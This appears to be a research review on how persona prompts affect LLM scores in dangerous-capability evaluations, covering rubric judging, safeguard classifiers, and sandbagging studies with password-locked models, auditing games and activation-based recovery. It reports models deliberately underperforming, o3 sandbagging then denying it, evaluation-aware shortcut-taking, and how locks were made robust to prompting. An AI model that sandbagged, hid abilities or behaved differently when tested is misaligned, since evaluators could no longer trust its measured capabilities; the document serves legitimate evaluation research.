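A persona that implies ignorance helps test whether roles affect ability at all. In *When a Kindergartener Solves Calculus*, Sarapat, Ruangtanusak and colleagues (2026) gave three small reasoning models six educational roles, from kindergartener to university teacher. The test had 1,568 multiple-choice questions from real exams, divided equally among four levels from elementary school to A-level, the exams British students take at about 18.

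With a plain prompt such as "You are a kindergarten student", the models kept nearly all their accuracy. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The last two columns cover only questions above the role's level, first with the plain prompt and then with an instruction added to answer "idk" to anything too advanced.

| Model | No role | Average of six roles | Above the role's level, plain prompt | Above the role's level, told to answer "idk" |
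|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 89.0 | 88.4 | 84.4 | 37.2 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 91.6 | 91.5 | 89.8 | 43.4 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 85.9 | 85.3 | 81.1 | 80.2 |

The university teacher, the closest of these roles to an expert persona, cannot have helped much. Scores varied so little across the six roles that no role could have beaten the no-role score by more than about 1.5 points in Gemma, or by as much as one point in the other two models. Scores near 90% leave limited room for improvement, but still more than 1.5 points.

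The explicit instruction worked on Gemma and Qwen but hardly affected OLMo. It also lowered Gemma's accuracy on questions within the role's level, from 91.2% to 78.8%. Sarapat and colleagues could get OLMo to hold back only by writing the start of its reasoning, with a reminder of the role and a statement that it would not attempt anything too hard. This lowered OLMo's accuracy to 24.9% on questions above the role's level, but also from 88.1% to 51.1% on questions within it.

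One of Qwen's chains of thought helps explain why the plain prompt did so little. Given a question from an advanced algebra exam, Qwen wrote that a kindergartener could not solve it. It concluded that the user probably wanted the correct answer in a childlike voice, then solved the problem in the normal way and used the role only to plan some cheerful wording. Sarapat and colleagues found that OLMo rarely mentioned its role while reasoning.

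This fits *ReasonIF* (2025), which found that large reasoning models often fail to follow instructions about how to reason. A persona may therefore change the tone of the final answer without changing the part of the response where the model solves the problem. However, a chain of thought does not always reliably show how a model reached its answer, and one example can only suggest this explanation.

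Sarapat and colleagues also tried the plain prompt on larger Gemma 4 models, with 26 and 31 billion parameters, and accuracy again barely changed from role to role. In *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, Balog and Bakken (2026) tested commercial models on 750 Norwegian reading questions and compared their scores with those of real pupils in grades 4 to 6. They told the models to answer as a typical fifth-grader who might make mistakes. GPT-5.4 still got 97.4% right and Gemini 3.7 Flash 98.5%, while the pupils averaged 68.7%.

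Reasoning training is not the only possible cause, because older models scored about the same on this test. GPT-4o-mini scored 95.8% and Llama 3.3 70B scored 96.6%. The questions may have been so easy for all of these models that a weak imitation of a child did not lower their scores. By contrast, Llama 3.1 8B, which sometimes refused maths problems when playing a kindergartener, was given problems that it often got wrong even without the persona.

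### Where a persona acts inside a model

In *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*, Poonia and Jain (2025) looked for the parts of a model that respond to a persona. They used three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters and changed one word in the system prompt, for example from "good student" to "bad student". The models then answered the MMLU questions without writing any reasoning.

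Activation patching copies activations, a model's internal values, from one run to another. The researchers took questions that a model answered correctly with one persona and incorrectly with another. They ran each question with the second persona, but replaced the activations in one layer with those from the run with the first persona. If this moved the model back towards the correct answer, that layer must have carried some of the persona's effect.

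In Llama 3.2 1B, the persona's effect depended most on the early feed-forward layers, which process each word separately, and the middle attention layers, which move information between words. In the first feed-forward layer, replacing the values at the persona word alone had nearly as much effect as replacing them at every word. It seems that the early layers build a meaning for the persona word and the middle attention layers then use it when the model chooses an answer.

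On average, negative personas such as "dumb student" lowered the probability of the correct answer by only 0.27 percentage points compared with positive ones. Out of 14,042 questions, the model got 272 right only as a good student and 245 right only as a bad student, so the persona changed answers in both directions and the changes mostly cancelled out. The net difference of 27 questions, or 0.2 percentage points, is not statistically significant (a paired test gives a z-score of about 1.2).

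Poonia and Jain's experiment shows that a persona word can change a model's answer directly, without changing how much the model writes. It does not show that the right persona unlocks hidden knowledge. A reasoning model may write thousands of words between reading the persona and giving its answer, and the experiment could not show how much of the effect would remain after that.

### What carries over to frontier models

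There are fairly strong reasons not to rely on the 2023 results. Reasoning models write out their working without a persona, and the arithmetic experiment shows that reinforcement learning lets developers build the best available approach into the default model. It would be surprising if telling a frontier model that it is an expert greatly improved its performance on maths or exam questions.

It is not clear that every improvement in training makes personas matter less. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) found that almost all the chat models it tested were less sensitive to prompt wording than the same models before instruction training. But Hu and colleagues found that personas did more damage in models with stronger training on system prompts. Both could be true, since a model can learn to ignore trivial changes in wording and still follow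 an assigned role closely. However, Hu and colleagues' pattern rests on a handful of small models, one of which scored below chance.

The kindergartener experiments also show only that a role often fails to reduce a model's ability, while an evaluator wants to know whether a role can increase it. The university teacher role and the maths expert roles in Oh and colleagues' tests give a little evidence on that, but all the models tested are much weaker than the best current ones.

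Most of the evidence also comes from questions whose answers a program can check, where RLVR works best. A program can check a software exploit but cannot easily check advice on a laboratory procedure, so developers may have had less opportunity to train models in the best approach to such advice. If expert personas still reveal hidden ability, they are more likely to do so on tasks like giving laboratory advice. Evaluators could look for this effect by testing current models on open-ended tasks like those *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* examines.

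## Open-ended tasks marked by a rubric

Many dangerous-capability tests have no answer key. They call for a plan, a laboratory protocol or advice, and an expert or another model marks the response against a rubric, which lists what a good answer should contain. In a biology trial in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, an expert marked novices' written protocols on 14 pass-or-fail items, weighted by importance. An expert persona has more room to raise a score on these tasks than on an exam, because a fuller answer can satisfy more items, whether the added material is useful or only looks useful.

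Rubric scores can change even when a model's ability does not. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 scored 0.77 on a long virology task, while two earlier models had scored 0.81 and 0.82. Anthropic attributed the lower score to shorter answers, which often skipped small steps that earn points on the rubric, rather than to a real loss of ability. A persona that makes answers longer could raise a score because the longer answers may include more of these steps.

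### Real requests with and without a role

In November 2026, Ji and colleagues published *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, the most direct test of this so far. They searched two collections of real chatbot conversations for requests in which the user gave the model a role and then a task. They wrote two versions of each request, one with the role and one without, and dropped tasks that depended on the role. Eight models each answered about 1,340 pairs. Both versions included the same one to three formal instructions, such as avoiding commas or writing exactly eight sentences. Another model then played the user and continued the conversation for up to five turns.

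The judge was Qwen3.5 397B, one of the eight models. For each task, a model wrote yes-or-no questions from the version without the role, and the judge applied them to both answers. The questions covered expert depth (such as awareness of trade-offs and unusual cases), correctness, completeness and unsupported specifics (statistics, citations or names that nothing in the conversation supported). The share of questions an answer passed was converted to a score from 1 to 5. A program checked the formal instructions.

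The table shows how scores changed when the role was present, in percentage points of each scale's maximum. A negative figure for avoiding unsupported specifics means the answers contained more unsupported specifics with the role than without it.

| Model | Expert depth | Correctness | Completeness | Avoiding unsupported specifics | Following formal instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 (four sizes) | +18.5 to +19.8 | +6.1 to +9.1 | +12.5 to +16.1 | −2.5 to +0.1 | −24.5 to −28.9 |
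| GPT-5.4 | +7.7 | +4.5 | +10.2 | +0.9 | −20.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +10.5 | +1.6 | +3.9 | −1.6 | −29.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +1.0 | +0.5 | +3.8 | −0.8 | −30.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.2 | −4.6 | −4.7 | −1.0 | −17.0 |

Because the scale starts at 1, the figures for the first four measures understate the change in questions passed. GPT-5.4 passed about 61% of the depth questions without a role and 71% with one. This gain is far larger than the point or two that expert personas usually add on questions with right answers. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not improve on the depth questions, and Llama's small gain was not statistically significant.

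In one pair, the user wanted a way to predict sepsis in patients with brain or spinal injuries. Without a role, the model gave a generic outline. When the words "as a data scientist" were added, it suggested methods suited to data with few sepsis cases and warned that a standard treatment can be dangerous after a brain injury. Its depth score rose from 1.0 to 4.2. The model already had this knowledge but did not use it in response to the plain request. However, that request did not specify how specialised the answer should be. Ji and colleagues did not test a request for a detailed, specialist-level answer without a role, which might have worked just as well.

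The fall in instruction-following is easier to trust, because a program marked the answers and adjusting for length barely changed the result. The biggest losses were on rules about the body of the text, such as word counts and forbidden words. One user asked for a short piece of search code and forbade commas. Without a persona, the model gave only the code. As an "analyst", it added a professional explanation that contained four commas and said the code had none, as instructed. This result doesn't fit well with Hu and colleagues' suggestion that personas put a model into an instruction-following mode, unless the model follows the role at the expense of its other instructions. If a capability test requires a strict output format, a persona could lower the model's score without lowering its ability.

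### Length and unsupported specifics

Roles made the answers longer, which could explain the higher scores. Ji and colleagues checked this in the four Qwen models, whose answers grew most. Depth rose by 0.97 points on the five-point scale overall, by 0.46 among pairs of similar length, and by 0.36 in a regression that adjusted for length. Completeness rose by 0.69 points overall, and by 0.23 and 0.21 in the same two length-controlled comparisons. More than half of each gain was therefore associated with longer answers, but a smaller gain remained after accounting for length.

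The small rise in unsupported specifics disappeared after the same adjustment. A role seems to add unsupported claims mainly by making the model write more, but someone using the answer still gets the extra claims. The researchers sorted 321 such failures from the largest Qwen model, found in 7.3% of its responses with a role. About a third were statistics, and a quarter were named institutions or other entities. Nobody checked whether the claims were true, so some may have been correct.

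One pair of responses shows how several effects can combine. A user asked for a medical case study with references to images. Without a role, the model refused, partly because the images did not exist. As a "medical researcher", it wrote a detailed study with unsupported citations and a doctor's signature. Its depth score rose from 1 to 5, while its score for avoiding unsupported specifics fell from 5.0 to 2.6. The refusal had earned full marks on that measure because it had none. An evaluator should count this pair as a change in willingness to answer, not as evidence of hidden knowledge.

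### How much depends on the judge

Ji and colleagues also had four models mark the same 200 pairs of answers, all written by the largest Qwen model. The table shows how the role affected marks on the five-point scale.

| Judge | Expert depth | Correctness | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 397B | +0.35 | +0.08 | +0.49 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | +0.37 | +0.02 | +0.63 |
| GPT-5.4 | +0.28 | −0.07 | +0.60 |
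| Claude Opus 4.8 | +0.05 | −0.15 | +0.52 |

All four judges rated the answers given with a role as more complete, but they disagreed about whether a role made answers more correct or less. The main correctness results, including the gain for GPT-5.4 and the loss for Claude Sonnet 4.6, come from the Qwen judge alone, so they are weak evidence. The size of the depth gain is also uncertain, because it depends heavily on the choice of tasks. The Qwen judge gave its own answers a gain of 0.35 on these 200 pairs, compared with 0.96 on the full set.

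Three people applied the checklists to 100 pairs of answers without knowing which answers came from prompts that assigned a role. They agreed with the judge about as often as they agreed with each other, so the judge evidently applied the checklists much as people do. This doesn't show that the checklists give credit for the right things, because the people and the judge all used the same ones.

The result also depends on how the judge compares answers. Llama's depth score barely changed when it was given a role, but when the judge saw both answers side by side, it preferred the one with the role for depth 65.8% of the time. A side-by-side preference can show which answer looks better, but not whether the difference is large enough to matter.

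When an evaluator compares marks with and without a persona, a model judge's preference for long answers will not cancel out, because the persona changes the length of the answers. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) lists this preference among the known biases of model judges, and *Autorubric* (2026), a framework for rubric marking, does not correct for it. Biases that come from the rubric's numbering or wording should largely cancel out if the evaluator uses the same rubric in both conditions. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) found that renumbering a rubric's levels, without changing their meaning, shifted the marks from every judge tested. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) examined whether a rubric's wording alone can predict the verdict.

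Taking a majority vote over several judgments from one judge corrects only some of its errors. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found that even advanced models made many errors on detailed rubric items, and that majority voting helped, but each added vote helped less. As with voting on answers, voting on judgments cannot correct an error that every vote shares.

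### Gains and losses that cancel out

An overall score can hide what a persona changed. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (Xiao et al., May 2026) compared plain expert prompts with roles retrieved for each question. In the better retrieval method, a search shortlisted the closest of 38 role descriptions and a Gemini model picked one. GPT-4o mini answered the questions, and Claude Haiku 4.5 marked each answer from 1 to 5 with no indication of which prompt had produced it.

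| Measure | No role | Plain expert | Retrieved role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 4.05 | 4.05 | 4.01 |
| Expert depth | 3.64 | 3.82 | 3.92 |
| Relevance | 4.75 | 4.73 | 4.78 |
| Safety | 4.69 | 4.63 | 4.81 |
| Clarity | 4.90 | 4.72 | 4.55 |
| Correctness on time-sensitive points | 3.95 | 3.96 | 3.91 |

The choice of rubric can decide whether a persona appears to help. With a retrieved role, depth rose by 0.29 and clarity fell by 0.35, but the overall average barely changed, from 4.39 without a role to 4.38 with one. A rubric that counted only accuracy and depth would show a gain of 0.12, while one that counted only accuracy and clarity would show a loss of 0.20.

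Accuracy did not rise with depth. The result comes from one older model marked by one judge, with no human check, and the judge may favour professional vocabulary. The same doubt applies to Hu and colleagues' gains on open-ended questions. The loss of clarity matters for dangerous-capability tests because a novice has to understand a plan to follow it.

### What a higher score would mean

Suppose a procedure depends on 20 details. In this invented example, the plain answer gives 10 of them, each with an 80% chance of being right. The answer with a persona gives all 20, each with a 75% chance. If the errors are independent, the results are:

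| What the evaluator counts | Plain answer | With persona |
|---|---|---|
| Details covered | 10 | 20 |
| Details right, on average | 8 | 15 |
| Details wrong, on average | 2 | 5 |
| Chance that the answer works exactly as written | 0% | 0.3% |

The persona would double the score under a rubric that measures coverage. A skilled user would benefit, because they could find the three additional errors and use the seven additional correct details. A novice who cannot find the errors would gain almost nothing.

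The same increase in rubric score could mean a real increase in risk in a cyber evaluation but very little in a biology evaluation, because an attacker can usually test code far faster than a laboratory procedure.

Confident errors are already a problem in these tests. According to Anthropic, chemists working with Claude Mythos 5 found that it stated sourced, estimated and invented figures with equal confidence, and they could tell them apart only by recalculating them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the later Mythos 5.1 reports that reviewers found figures that proved to be guesses. Users who knew how to challenge the model were more likely to catch its errors. A persona that encourages more detail could make the problem worse.

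Some rubrics count fatal errors separately. In an April 2026 trial, Anthropic had biologists write a long virology protocol, which graders marked out of 96 points. The graders also checked for 18 critical failures, any of which would make the procedure fail. Protocols written with Claude Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for an earlier model, and nobody produced a complete protocol. If a persona raised the points total but left the critical failures unchanged, the extra points would be weak evidence that the procedure would work. If the persona removed some critical failures, the procedure might still fail, but an expert would have less to fix.

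### Checks that separate useful content from confident detail

The simplest check is to mark correctness separately from depth and deduct marks for wrong details. A checklist that only rewards including a figure gives a guess the same credit as a correct value. The evaluator should also include a prompt that asks for a thorough, specialist-level answer without assigning a role. If that prompt scores as well as the persona prompt, the improvement came from the request for detail rather than the persona.

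Experts should mark the answers without knowing which prompt produced them, which requires removing phrases that reveal the role, such as "As an analyst". The experts also need expertise in the exact subject being tested. One reviewer in Anthropic's April tests warned that the model may seem most helpful in the subjects users know least, partly because they cannot recognise its mistakes there.

Evaluators should choose the answers for expert marking at random. In *The Persona Paradox* (2026), three clinicians blindly compared answers from medical and non-medical personas, but only on 50 cases selected from those where the model judges clearly agreed. Agreement on such cases may overstate how well the judges do on closer ones. If experts can mark only a sample, model judges from at least two developers should mark the rest, and the evaluator should report each judge's results separately.

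The strongest way to check an answer is to run it, where that is safe. For cyberattacks, testers can try an exploit against an isolated copy of a system. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) defines its highest cyber threshold in terms of finding and exploiting unknown flaws in well-protected systems, and a persuasive written plan cannot show that a model can do this. In biology, testers can run some of the computer work. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* combines manual assessment by scientists with tasks such as writing code for a laboratory robot. However, Anthropic warns that the automatic scoring of one of its biology tests can pass designs that would not work and reject some that might.

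Laboratory trials with people come closer to real use, and their results can differ sharply from those of written tests. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) notes that leading models outperform experts on written biology benchmarks. But in its randomised trial, 5.2% of novices with access to models completed the core laboratory workflow, compared with 6.6% of those without, and the difference was not statistically significant.

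Such trials are too expensive to repeat for every prompt, and small ones could not detect a modest persona effect. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) notes that some earlier studies had only 8 to 10 participants. A more practical approach is to list the specific claims that appear only in answers given under a persona prompt and have an expert check each one. The evaluator can then report how many were correct, how many were wrong, and how many would have changed whether the plan worked.

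## When a model withholds what it can do

Careful marking cannot correct a low score when the model's answers don't reflect what it can do. The model may have refused the question or sandbagged, which means deliberately doing worse than it could. A safeguard outside the model, such as a filter that reads each prompt, may also have blocked or weakened the answer. An evaluator who mistakes any of these for inability will underestimate the model. A persona is likely to affect each of them differently.

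### Testing models without refusals

Refusals are usually easy to recognise. Personas can change how often the model refuses, which is one reason to compare prompts on a helpful-only version, trained not to refuse.

Testers also prefer a version of the model that doesn't refuse when no persona is involved. They learn nothing about a model's ability from a question it refuses, and models are most likely to refuse questions on the subjects that dangerous-capability evaluations cover. Anyone who obtains the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained network) may also be able to train the refusals away, so a developer deciding how closely to guard the weights needs to know what the model could do without them.

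Usually only the developer has a version of the model that never refuses, so outside testers need the developer's permission to use it. Even that version may hide some of its ability. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) warn that training against refusals addresses only explicit refusals and could teach a model to underperform without saying so.

### Blocked answers from Claude Fable 5

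In June 2026, outside testers had trouble separating Claude Fable 5's results from the effects of Anthropic's safeguards. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems* (2026), an article in the newsletter The Batch, separate programs called classifiers screened every prompt for questions about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and AI engineering. Flagged prompts never reached Fable 5. In Anthropic's apps, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered them instead, and the coding tool Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log entry rather than in the answer. Testers who used the programming interface got a refusal, and could either count it as a failure or send the prompt to Opus 4.8.

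The scoring of blocked questions made a large difference on science tests. The testing company Vals AI recorded 93.18% for Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, when Opus 4.8 answered the questions that were flagged and blocked. Counting those questions as wrong cut the score to 55.56% and moved Fable 5 from 2nd place to 94th.

Together, though, the two scores put limits on how well Fable 5 did on the questions it received. Let b be the percentage of questions that the classifiers blocked. Opus 4.8 supplied the 37.6 points between the two scores, so b is at least 37.6. Fable 5 itself got 55.56% of all the questions right, so b is at most 44.4. Its accuracy on the questions it received is:

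accuracy = 55.56 / (100 − b)

This is between 89% and 100%. Anyone who saw only the 55.56% would badly underestimate the model's knowledge of science. (The blocked questions may have been harder or easier than the rest, so the range does not apply to the whole test.)

The problem was hardly visible in general scores. Fable 5's result on Vals AI's overall index fell only from 75.14% to 74.92% when refusals counted as failures. But Vals AI also reported that the model refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions, so testing the public version revealed almost nothing about the abilities that matter most in a dangerous-capability evaluation. The AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* describes Claude Mythos as the version without safeguards. Trusted organisations could use it, but the independent benchmark testers could not.

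A persona cannot improve a model's answer to a prompt that the model never receives. But it could change whether the classifier flags the prompt, and naming a sensitive field might make a flag more likely. If a persona changes the score of a model with this kind of safeguard, the evaluator should check which model wrote each answer before drawing conclusions about ability.

Another of Fable 5's safeguards was harder to detect. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that the model was to give weaker help with cutting-edge AI development without telling the user. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Ready, 2026) quotes Anthropic's documentation, which lists the possible methods as changing the prompt, altering the model's activations or applying a small amount of fine-tuning. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03%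 of traffic. After researchers objected, the company apologised and said it would make the limits visible.

A tester who ran into the hidden version would have seen a poor answer with no explanation, which is also what a sandbagging model produces. But the cause would have been the developer's decision, not something the model had learned to do in tests.

### What could trigger sandbagging

*Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) describes sandbagging as context-dependent, since the model shows less of an ability under evaluation than it would elsewhere. Sometimes a developer has trained or instructed the model to do this, and sometimes the behaviour comes from objectives the model has learned. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) cites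 a case, possibly of the second kind, in which OpenAI's o3 strategically underperformed on a fictional safety evaluation and then denied it.

Whether a persona could undo sandbagging probably depends on what triggers it. If a model underperforms when it recognises a test, a persona might make the prompt look more or less like a test. If training has tied the underperformance to the default Assistant character, another character might not underperform. But if the model does badly on a subject in all circumstances, changing its persona would probably have no effect. A persona can also cause underperformance, as when researchers told models to answer only what a kindergartener would know.

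### Password-locked models

Sandbagging is hard to study in ordinary models because nobody knows how well they could have done. Researchers therefore train models to hide an ability. A password-locked model performs well only when the prompt contains a particular password. One way to make such a model is to train a strong model to imitate a weaker one unless the password is present.

The score with the password shows how much ability the model is hiding, so researchers can measure how much of it another method recovers:

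recovery = (score with the method − locked score) / (unlocked score − locked score)

For example, one of Taylor and colleagues' locked models scored 75% on a set of reasoning tasks without the password and 90% with it. If a persona raised the locked score to 78%, it would have recovered 3 of the 15 hidden points, or 20%. (The persona result is invented.)

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues introduced password-locked models, which hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password, in 2024 and found that fine-tuning reliably recovered the hidden ability. In 2025, *The Elicitation Game* added a kind whose ability is harder to recover. It combined the password with circuit-breaking, a form of training that disrupts the model's activations when it attempts the locked task. Prompting recovered the hidden ability of both kinds on multiple-choice questions, but on programming tasks only fine-tuning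 worked on the circuit-broken models.

The difference may have something to do with answer length. A multiple-choice answer can be a single letter, while a program requires many correct steps in a row, and circuit-breaking acts throughout the response. The programming result is more worrying for evaluators because a cyberattack or a laboratory plan also takes many steps.

### An auditing game

Taylor and colleagues, most of whom work at AISI, tested whether evaluators could find sandbagging models. One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged. A second team had 160 person-hours to identify them, using prompts, transcripts and tools that read the models' activations.

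One of the sandbagging models, Cedar, imitated a much smaller model on a wide range of tasks unless the prompt began with three meaningless symbols. The other, Oak, underperformed only on capture-the-flag tasks, which are hacking puzzles. It did well on these when the description of its tools was indented by two spaces instead of the usual four. An evaluator could accidentally unlock a model like Oak while adding a persona, then attribute the improvement to the persona.

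The second team classified only one of the five models correctly. It relied mainly on prompting, including worked examples and sixteen system prompts, some of which were irrelevant text such as Bible verses. The team expected sandbagging models to improve more than honest ones. Instead, Cedar improved less than the ordinary small model used for comparison, and unrelated prompts sometimes raised honest models' scores just as much. The team concluded that Cedar was the only model fit for release.

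An evaluator should therefore not treat a gain from a persona as a sign of sandbagging, or the lack of a gain as reassurance. In their main results, Taylor and colleagues pool the system prompts and give no separate figure for an expert persona.

Cedar was trained on answers given in several roles, including a pirate and a rigorous scientist. The team that built it had noticed that models trained only on standard prompts improved a lot when given worked examples, so the team varied the prompts to make the lock more robust. A developer who wanted to hide an ability could use the same method to train a model to hide it even when prompted to act as an expert.

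Prompting worked better in an easier trial game. The prompt "You are a helpful, harmless and honest language model" reliably recovered the programming ability of one sandbagging model, which had learned from examples of deliberate mistakes, and did not affect the original model. The researchers discovered this effect only after the trial had ended. The prompt describes the default character rather than an expert. It also produced a 10% improvement on science questions in the trial's other sandbagging model, which had learned from a weaker model's genuine mistakes, but that improvement did not consistently recur.

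Fine-tuning worked much better. Once the second team had permission to train the models, training on a single correct demonstration of a task recovered all of Cedar's hidden performance on it. The team ran out of time to try this on Oak's hacking tasks, but a later analysis found that it would have raised Oak's score by about 35 points, compared with 13 for the password. Honest models sometimes improved too, by 10 points in one case, so fine-tuning is a poor way to prove that a model was sandbagging. That doesn't matter to an evaluator who only wants to know what the model can do.

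Evaluators may need a demonstration from the task they are testing. Training on other tasks recovered much of Cedar's ability but almost none of Oak's. Training the models not to refuse recovered nothing from either, and most scores fell. Training against refusals had worked in earlier experiments, but often with examples much closer to the test. So an evaluator cannot assume that a helpful-only version of a model isn't sandbagging.

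### Recovering ability from inside the model

Researchers have since recovered hidden ability by changing a model's activations directly. In August 2026, Le, Tan and Williams-King, in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026), compared a model's activations when it answered honestly with those when it sandbagged. The average difference between them gives a direction, v. If h is an activation and t is its usual position along v when the model is honest, the method changes h to:

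new h = h − (h · v)v + t v

The subtraction removes the activation's current position along v, and the last term replaces it with the honest position. On multiple-choice questions, this method recovered 94% to 101% of the hidden performance in eleven password-locked models, about as much as fine-tuning did.

In the model that the researchers examined most closely, they moved the activations from the locked position towards the honest one. Accuracy stayed low until they were about 60% of the way there, then rose sharply. If a prompt can push a model in the same direction, a persona that pushes it only halfway might not raise the score, even though the ability is there. This is only a possibility, because the researchers moved the activations directly and not with prompts.

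Le and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to make a small model answer wrongly whenever the prompt suggested an evaluation. The model got 85% of questions right without such a cue and 4% with one. This is closer to the behaviour evaluators worry about than a response to a meaningless password is. The method recovered about 99% of the difference, but it needs a few examples of the model behaving honestly to find the direction, and an evaluator testing an unfamiliar model may not have them. It also failed on a circuit-broken model.

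In November 2026, Niyigaba and colleagues tried switching off a small share of a model's attention heads, the components that move information between words. They chose the heads whose activity became less connected to that of related heads when the model sandbagged. In four models told to answer exam questions wrongly, this recovered more accuracy than switching off random heads and never lowered honest accuracy by more than 1.25 points. This method also requires a comparison with honest behaviour.

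Neither method uses a persona, and none of the main findings from these experiments on hidden ability compares an expert persona with no persona. The results for other prompts give little reason to expect a persona to get past a well-made lock.

### Having the model write the user's turn

A different kind of role change has revealed hidden facts in models that Cywiński and colleagues trained to use a secret while denying that they knew it. One model gave advice suited to a user of a particular gender but claimed not to know the user's gender. Another followed an instruction hidden in encoded text, and a third gave hints about a secret word.

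One of the most successful ways to discover the secrets was to have the model write the user's next message instead of its own, then have a second model guess the secret from that text. The idea is that training teaches the Assistant to keep the secret, so the model may not keep it when writing as someone else. The second model guessed the user's gender and the hidden instruction correctly more than 90% of the time, but did much worse on the secret word. Cywiński and colleagues think this is because training had strongly suppressed that word.

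Leaving the Assistant character may not have been necessary. Writing the opening words of the Assistant's reply and letting the model continue also succeeded more than 90% of the time on the same two secrets. Both methods start the model partway through a sentence that leads towards the secret, which could explain much of their success.

An expert persona does neither of these things. A model told that it is a chemistry expert still writes the Assistant's reply, with a different description of who the Assistant is, so any training that restricts the Assistant's replies could still apply. The kind of information also matters, because a model can reveal a secret in a word or two but needs sustained work to complete a difficult task. Taylor and colleagues also had their models write user messages, hoping that the sandbagging models would reveal that they were sandbagging, but these did so no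 more often than the honest models.

### One line about a benchmark

Telling a model about its situation can change its behaviour even if the prompt gives it no new role. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a November 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, peralice tested Claude Fable 5.2 on a task designed to tempt it into a forbidden shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs. When the prompt began with a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line hardly affected the earlier Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%.

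peralice describes the work as very tentative. The comparison covers one artificial task, and peralice chose the line because it had seemed the most telling change in earlier tests. The comparison also measures cheating, which can inflate a score, rather than ability. Still, a drop from 34% to 7% is large for a line that gives no help with the task.

An expert persona could also affect whether a model treats a question as a test. It might make the question look like a request from a working scientist, or like a standard test prompt. If the model performs differently in tests, the persona could raise or lower the score without changing what the model can do. Keeping the rest of the prompt identical does not remove this risk, because the persona itself may signal a test.

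Anthropic's own audits suggest that awareness of testing often influences what its models do. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that the model's internal activity linked awareness of a test to a specific choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema points out that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the models' behaviour changed, or in which direction. These were also audits of conduct, so the percentages don't measure how often the models underperform in capability tests.

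### How realistic the locked models are

A password-locked model responds to a particular string or layout, so a persona's meaning may make no difference to it. But a model that reasons about whether to underperform could treat the persona as evidence of who is asking and why. Cedar's resistance to prompts therefore does not prove that a persona would fail on a model that reasons this way.

A model's reasoning about underperformance could also reveal that it is sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues trained Cedar and Oak to underperform automatically, so neither had to work out in its chain of thought when to do so. A model without that training might have to reason about whether it was being tested and how badly to perform, and an evaluator might be able to read that reasoning. Taylor and colleagues think current models probably could not reliably sandbag undetected without special training,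 although they offer no strong assurance of this.

A model that chose to underperform might resist the methods that work on locks. It could do well during fine-tuning to avoid further changes, then underperform again on other tasks. The success of a single demonstration on Cedar and Oak may therefore make fine-tuning look more dependable than it is. Both models were also derived from Llama 3.3 70B.

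Le and colleagues recovered ability from models that sandbagged because of a prompt, a password or reinforcement learning, but each cause involved a different direction in the activations. Sandbagging that developed without anyone intending it might involve another direction.

An evaluator who suspects sandbagging still has better reason to fine-tune the model on a correct demonstration than to try another persona. This is practical for a programming problem with a known solution. But Taylor and colleagues note that nobody may be able to write a good enough demonstration for an open-ended task such as planning research, and their experiments did not cover such tasks.

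## Adding persona prompts to a dangerous-capability evaluation

Testing persona prompts takes time and computing power away from other elicitation methods. Whether the prompts are worth testing depends on what evaluators already do to draw out a model's ability and how close the model's score is to a threshold.

### How evaluators and developers elicit ability now

Under AISI's elicitation protocol, researchers choose a baseline, decide on the type of analysis and run a pilot study. They find and fix glaring failures, then try every prompting technique that could help, including chain of thought. They also guard against data leakage, where information from the test tasks gets into the method under test. They report both negative and positive results so that colleagues don't repeat the work.

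METR (2024) wrote its example evaluation protocol for risks from autonomous systems, but suggested that its elicitation guidelines could help with any evaluation that depends on a model's abilities. METR's *autonomy evals guide* also warns that evaluators may overestimate a model if they mistake real failures for spurious ones.

OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra with scaffolds and prompts "where relevant" and called the resulting scores a lower bound, since fine-tuning, longer runs or other prompts might reveal more capability. The number of attempts varied. On ExploitBench, where the model turns known browser-engine flaws into working attacks, it had five attempts at each flaw and got credit for anything it achieved in any of them. For the most demanding biology tests, OpenAI also used a helpful-only version of the model.

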